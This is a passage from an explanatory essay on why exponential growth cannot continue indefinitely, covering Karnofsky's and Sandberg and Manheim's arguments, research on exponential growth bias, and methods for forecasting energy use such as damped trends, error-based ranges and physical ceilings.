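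Karnofsky credits an earlier analysis on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Hanson (2009) wrote *Limits to growth* in response to Caplan's post about simulations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's calculation, which assumes that the economy keeps doubling every 15 years or so. After 10,000 years it would be 10²⁰⁰ times larger, and each atom in the Galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences could ever be good enough to account for that much growth.

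Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year cannot continue indefinitely, and he describes three alternatives. Growth could slow and eventually stop, which he calls stagnation. It could accelerate until it reached a limit. Or a disaster could cause the economy to collapse and never regain its present growth. Stagnation in this sense need not mean poverty. If the economy grew by the same amount every year, equal to two percent of today's size, its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero, but after 8,200 years it would be 165 times its present size.

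Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the past several thousand years. It could accelerate again if people found a way to copy human minds or something that did the same work, because more minds could make more discoveries. He names advanced AI as one possibility. But faster growth would also reach the limits sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years before reaching limits like the one in his calculation, and every month for only about 20 years.

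The arithmetic gives no reason to expect acceleration rather than stagnation. Karnofsky bases his case for acceleration partly on a curve that David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted to the history of the world economy. Extending the curve gives infinite growth this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean the fastest growth possible until the economy reaches its limits. This is also an extrapolation, and he notes that researchers disagree about whether the curve has the right shape.

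### Could value keep growing without more atoms?

Some readers objected that a product's value is not tied to the number of atoms in it, so the economy could keep growing as people found better ways to arrange the same matter. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepted that this was possible in theory and said he had never meant his calculation as a mathematical proof. He then worked out how valuable things would have to become.

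Karnofsky imagines the best second of someone's life and supposes that it is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines as many people as there are atoms in the Galaxy, each living a year in which every second is that good. Two percent annual growth would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. (He uses 3 × 10⁸ seconds in a year, ten times too many. The correct number gives about 9,000 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better.

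Karnofsky thinks that people could create so much value only if they learned the basic principles of what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce them. If they did, he would expect the economy to grow very quickly to its maximum rather than by two percent a year for thousands of years. He also asks why anyone should expect steady growth to last 10,000 years when it has lasted only about two centuries.

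His reply is persuasive if economic growth means growth in whatever people really value, an assumption he states openly. GDP is a less certain guide over such long periods. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing the prices and quantities of similar goods from one year to the next, and they can chain these comparisons over decades. But after thousands of years, the economy might have no goods in common with today's, and a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in measured GDP might not mean that life was 10⁷⁰ times better.

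In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) considered growth over 100,000 years, roughly the time light needs to cross the Galaxy. Growth of 2 percent a year would multiply the economy by 10⁸⁶⁰. They compared this with deliberately absurd estimates of what the Galaxy could produce. If all its mass became plutonium, at about five dollars a milligram, the return on everything people could invest today would average only 0.075 percent a year. If its mass became human beings who each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, the return would still be only about 0.3 percent.

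Sandberg and Manheim conclude that long-run economic growth cannot be faster than polynomial, because the speed of light limits how quickly we can reach new matter as well as new starlight. To get from this physical limit to an economic one, they also have to assume that a kilogram of matter can produce only a limited amount of value. Almost everyone would accept that some maximum exists, but estimating it requires a judgement about minds and what they can enjoy.

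Physics limits how much information matter can hold, and Sandberg and Manheim use this limit to argue that value must be finite, even in a much broader sense than GDP. They estimate that the Galaxy could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write out a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. If value were the largest number anyone could write down, two percent growth could continue for about 3 × 10¹³⁵ years before reaching that limit. They reject that idea of value because storing an enormous number does not make anyone's life better.

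## Why do people extend growth rates too far, and what works better?

People make two opposite mistakes about steady growth. Most people who hear a growth rate guess too low a total, which a calculator can correct. Forecasters calculate the total correctly but often expect the rate to last too long, so their totals are too high even with the right arithmetic. In 1972, for example, some US forecasters expected the country to use 201 EJ of energy in 2000. They calculated compound growth correctly but assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 percent a year for another 28 years.

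### Guessing too low

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria measured it in 1975 by asking people to extend growing series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives an example of such a series, an index that starts at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. The index grows by a factor of about 2.72 each year, so it will reach 22,026 in 1980.

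Most people's answers in the 1975 study fitted a simple formula:

guess = last value × (αeᵝᵇ)ⁿ

Here b is the true continuous growth rate and n is the number of years ahead. β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is a correction that was usually close to 1. A perfect guesser would have a β of 1. Most people had a β of about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, b is 1. If α is also 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would multiply by 1.22 each year and guess about 400 for 1980, while someone with a β of 0.04 would guess about 180.

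*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people do not extend exponential trends any better when they see more of the series. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, whether they answered by pointing to a place on the chart or by giving a number.

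The bias also shows up in people's finances. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe it as a tendency to treat exponential growth as linear. They used household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people to estimate the total cost of a $1,000 purchase paid for in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 might say 20 percent, but the true rate is about 35 percent because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households. This correlation doesn't prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

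Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, call the evidence for the bias "wide and robust". Most of the experiments used growth much faster than two percent a year. The bias seems to be weaker when growth is slower, but it could still matter over a long period. Someone who treats two percent growth as linear would expect energy use to triple in a century, but it would grow 7.2-fold.

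### Doubling times and other aids

People estimate growth more accurately when they hear a doubling time instead of a percentage. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many people would catch a disease. The correct answers imply that the outbreak started with 974 cases and spread for 30 days.

| How the question stated the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of people with the bias |
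|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Participants did even worse when estimating how many cases slower growth would prevent. Cutting growth from 26 to 9 percent a day would prevent 986,330 cases, but the median answer was 8,600. People who make the same mistake about energy would underestimate the effect of a small change in the growth rate.

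Presenting growth as decline also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank by a constant percentage, and the best quarter answered correctly. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Growth in energy use can likewise be presented as a decline in the ratio of absorbed sunlight to energy use. At two percent growth, this ratio would fall from 6,400 now to about 880 after a century and to 1 after 443 years.

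Logarithmic charts have had mixed results in helping people judge exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the Covid pandemic, participants guessed far too low on ordinary charts and nearly right on logarithmic ones. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people guessed too high on logarithmic charts and often misread their tick marks.

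Even a short reminder can improve people's estimates of growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Those participants then described the past week's growth more accurately. However, people may not look for such help. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even with money at stake.

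### Why forecasters expect growth to last

Exponential growth bias can make an excessive forecast look reasonable. Growth of 3.6 percent a year for 28 years multiplies energy use by 2.7, but a reader who assumes linear growth would expect it only to double. The bias does not explain why forecasters chose that rate for such a long period, but studies of past forecasts suggest several reasons.

The simplest forecasts leave out the cause of the growth. A forecaster plots energy use on a logarithmic scale, draws a straight line through the points and extends it. Time is the only input, so the forecast can't show when the cause of the growth is about to disappear. Craig and colleagues argue that this method also discourages people from looking for the cause. They note that economists often call a fixed growth rate "constant" or a "steady state", although the quantity keeps rising.

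Adding another variable is not enough if its link to energy use can change. Chauncey Starr, for example, tied energy use to national output and assumed that output would keep growing at its past rate. After 1973, both the link and the growth rate changed. Craig and colleagues contrast this with the orbit of a satellite, which engineers can predict accurately because the laws governing it stay the same.

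Some forecasters have something to sell, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1962. A political goal can also produce a forecast of sudden change. In 1973, President Nixon announced a plan to cut American oil imports to zero by 1980 and illustrated it with a graph. Craig and colleagues, one of whom was working in Washington at the time, say the graph had little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

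Forecasters may also assume that laws will not change, as the EIA does in its main projection. The EIA says this projection is not a prediction, but Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* that the agency treats it as its best estimate when measuring its own past errors. Many analysts and officials also treat it as a best estimate.

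Forecasters can give recent conditions too much weight. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, found that the IEA's projections of oil prices mostly followed the price in the year before each report. Between its 2014 and 2015 reports, the IEA cut its projected price for 2020 from $112 a barrel to $80.

Finally, forecasters usually make their ranges too narrow. The EIA publishes high and low scenarios alongside its main projection. Kaack and colleagues checked 18 quantities in the editions from 2003 to 2014, and on average only 14 percent of the actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The EIA does not attach probabilities to these scenarios, but a reader could easily assume they cover the likely outcomes.

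Forecasters could learn about these problems by reviewing their own records, but Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely do this.

### Building demand up from its uses

In end-use analysis, a forecaster estimates each use of energy separately and adds up the results. For air conditioning in homes, the calculation could be

energy use = number of homes × share with air conditioning × energy used per air-conditioned home

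The method makes some limits obvious. Suppose that half of all homes have air conditioning and the share grows by five percent a year. It reaches 100 percent after about 14 years. A forecaster who extends the trend for 30 years is assuming that 216 percent of homes will have air conditioning. Once every home has it, the forecaster needs another reason to expect further growth.

End-use analysis can also account for new efficiency standards and the physical limits of machines. Craig and colleagues give driving as another example of a limit, because people will spend only so many hours a day in a car.

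The method is weak because the forecaster has to know what people will use energy for. A list of electricity uses from 1990 would not have included AI. Craig and colleagues add that specialists can put too much faith in a new device, or be so absorbed in small improvements to old ones that they miss a revolutionary invention. The method also tends to neglect how prices and incomes affect each other across the economy. Many electric utilities therefore combine it with statistical trends.

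### Splitting growth into population, income and energy intensity

Another approach is to split total energy use into three factors:

energy use = population × output per person × energy per unit of output

Suppose population grows by 0.9 percent a year, output per person grows by 2 percent, and energy intensity falls by 1.5 percent. Energy use then grows by about 1.4 percent a year. If all three rates stayed constant, it would rise from 19 TW to 38 TW in 50 years.

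That is still plain exponential growth, so the split is useful only if the forecaster has separate evidence about at least one factor. Population is the best candidate, because it may stop growing this century. If its growth rate fell steadily to zero over the 50 years and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would reach 30 TW instead of 38 TW.

The factors can affect one another. Higher energy prices, for instance, may slow the economy and encourage people to save energy. A forecaster should check each factor against the record, since the EIA's early projections had large errors in output and energy intensity that happened to cancel out.

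System dynamics models go further by describing how one quantity changes another. In these models, exponential growth appears only if the modeller includes a feedback that produces it, such as more people having more children. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that predicted economic and ecological collapse. According to Craig and colleagues, that result depended on treating resources as fixed stocks, and the tendency to collapse disappeared when other modellers allowed for innovation and substitution. Modellers who state the causes of growth make their assumptions easier to criticise, but those assumptions can still be wrong.

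### Damped trends

A forecaster who cannot say why growth will slow can still allow for the chance that it will. A damped trend starts at the recent growth rate and shrinks it by a fixed proportion each year. Applied to percentage growth, the formula is

ln P(h) = ln P₀ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × ln(1 + g)

Here h is the number of years ahead and φ is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1. If φ were 1, the bracket would equal h and the formula would give ordinary exponential growth. With φ below 1, the sum in the bracket stays below φ/(1 − φ), so energy use levels off at a maximum.

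The table projects 19 TW forward from a growth rate of two percent.

| Years from now | Constant 2% | Damped, φ = 0.98 | Damped, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.2 TW | 22.7 TW | 22.1 TW |
| 20 | 28.2 TW | 26.2 TW | 24.2 TW |
| 50 | 51.1 TW | 35.2 TW | 26.9 TW |
| Eventual maximum | None | 50.1 TW | 27.7 TW |

After 50 years, the constant-rate forecast of energy use is 45 percent higher than the forecast with a damping factor of 0.98 and 90 percent higher than the one with a factor of 0.95. A straight line fitted to the record since 1965 would add 12 TW and reach about 31 TW, between the two damped forecasts.

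Total future growth equals φ/(1 − φ) years of growth at the original rate. That is 49 years when φ is 0.98 but only 19 years when φ is 0.95. A forecaster can choose φ by finding which value would have worked best on past data.

Damping would have improved the American forecast of 1972. With the same starting level and growth rate, a damping factor of 0.95 gives 125 EJ for 2000, which is 19 percent too high, and a factor of 0.98 gives 158 EJ, which is 50 percent too high. The original forecast was 91 percent too high.

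Damping the growth rate would have made a forecast from 1950 worse. World energy use had grown by 1.4 percent a year over the previous half century. Continuing at that rate would have multiplied it by 1.3 over the next 20 years, and a damping factor of 0.95 would have lowered that multiple to 1.2. Energy use actually grew 2.4-fold because growth sped up.

Forecasting competitions, which test many methods on the same past data, provide broader evidence. The M3 competition (results published in 2000) used 3,003 time series, and the M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000. In both, trend forecasts were more accurate on average with damping than without it. But the forecasts of yearly data went only six years ahead, so the results are weak evidence about energy use in 50 years.

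### Scenarios and ranges from past errors

A scenario describes what could happen under stated conditions. Analysts typically choose figures for population, economic growth, technology and policy, then use a model to calculate how much energy people would use. In 2015, for example, the IEA published one scenario that kept existing policies unchanged, another that added planned policies, and a third that limited global warming to 2°C. Comparing them shows how much difference policy could make.

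Scenarios are better for exploring "what if" questions than for predicting what will probably happen. Paltsev notes that a wide set of scenarios can leave the public thinking that almost anything is possible. He also finds that scenarios have tended to make the future look too much like the recent past.

Forecasters can estimate the missing probabilities from past errors. They collect old forecasts, calculate how far each was from the actual value, and group the errors by how many years ahead each forecast was made. The spread of errors in each group gives a range for new forecasts made equally far ahead. Suppose five-year forecasts of world energy use have had errors with a standard deviation of four percent. If a new five-year forecast is 21 TW and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 95 percent chance that actual use will be between 19.3 and 22.7 TW. Meteorologists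 use a similar method to draw the cone around a hurricane's expected path.

Kaack and colleagues tested this on the EIA's projections. They compared four ways of drawing ranges, using errors and historical values up to 2002 as starting data and testing on the editions from 2003 to 2014. Narrow ranges that were close to what happened scored best. A normal distribution based on past errors came first for 9 of the 18 quantities and first or second for 14. It did significantly better than the EIA's scenarios for nearly all the quantities.

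In the same data, the simpler fix of subtracting the usual past error from the next forecast made the EIA's projections less accurate for most of the quantities.

A range of this kind is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones. Kaack and colleagues had only about 30 years of projections, and they warn that a normal distribution may make extreme errors look too unlikely. Nobody has a long enough record of 50-year forecasts to draw a reliable range for 2075. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, Craig and his co-authors advise choosing strategies that rely less on forecasts for decisions that depend on such distant years. For instance, a utility could add capacity in small steps instead of committing to five reactors at once.

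### Checking a forecast against a ceiling

The formula for the time to a physical ceiling can also test whether a forecast looks too far ahead. If constant growth would reach the ceiling before the forecast ends, the forecast is impossible. Rearranging the formula gives the highest constant growth rate that a forecast of H years could use:

g = (C/P₀)^(1/H) − 1

The table applies this to world energy use and to data centres. For world energy use, the ceiling is 10,400 TW, the level at which waste heat would cause 6°C of warming. For data centres, it is 28,600 TWh, the world's present electricity use.

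| Length of forecast | Highest rate for world energy use | Highest rate for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 88% a year | 50% a year |
| 25 years | 29% a year | 18% a year |
| 50 years | 13% a year | 8.5% a year |
| 100 years | 6.5% a year | 4.2% a year |
| 300 years | 2.1% a year | 1.4% a year |

Data centres' growth of 17 percent a year barely passes when forecast over 25 years and clearly fails over 50. Growth of 2 percent a year in world energy use narrowly passes even over 300 years.

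Growth normally slows before it reaches a ceiling, so a forecaster should stop relying on a constant rate before then. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has already fallen by a quarter when the total reaches a quarter of the maximum. At a constant 17 percent a year, the total would then need two more doublings, or about nine years, to reach the maximum. If the ceiling for data centres were the world's present electricity use, growth at that rate would reach it in 2051, but the assumption of a constant rate would become doubtful by the early 2040s.

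A forecast can pass this test and still be badly wrong. The 1972 forecast of 201 EJ a year is only 6.4 TW, far below any limit set by sunlight or waste heat. Over a few decades, growth is more likely to be limited by things such as the number of homes, the cost of fuel or the time it takes to build power stations. Forecasters can put these limits into the same formula, but the limits can change.

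### Where plain extrapolation is hard to beat

Over a few years, extending the recent trend works well because energy use rarely changes direction quickly. Kaack and colleagues found that even assuming no change from the latest figure was more accurate than the EIA's main projection for 10 of the 18 quantities. A straight line through the previous seven years was significantly more accurate than the projection for eight, though they chose seven years because it worked best in the test period. Both methods benefited from a decade in which several trends, including electricity sales, had flattened.

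World totals are also fairly easy to forecast a few years ahead. Paltsev reports that the IEA's 2005 projection of world energy demand in 2010 was off by only 2.5 percent, even though the agency did not foresee the 2008 recession. Its 1994 projection for the same year was off by 10 percent.

If energy use starts at 19 TW and grows at two percent a year, a constant-rate forecast and one with a damping factor of 0.95 differ by 1.4 percent after five years, less than the IEA's error over the same length of time. After 16 years the two forecasts differ by 11 percent, slightly more than the IEA's error in its 1994 projection.
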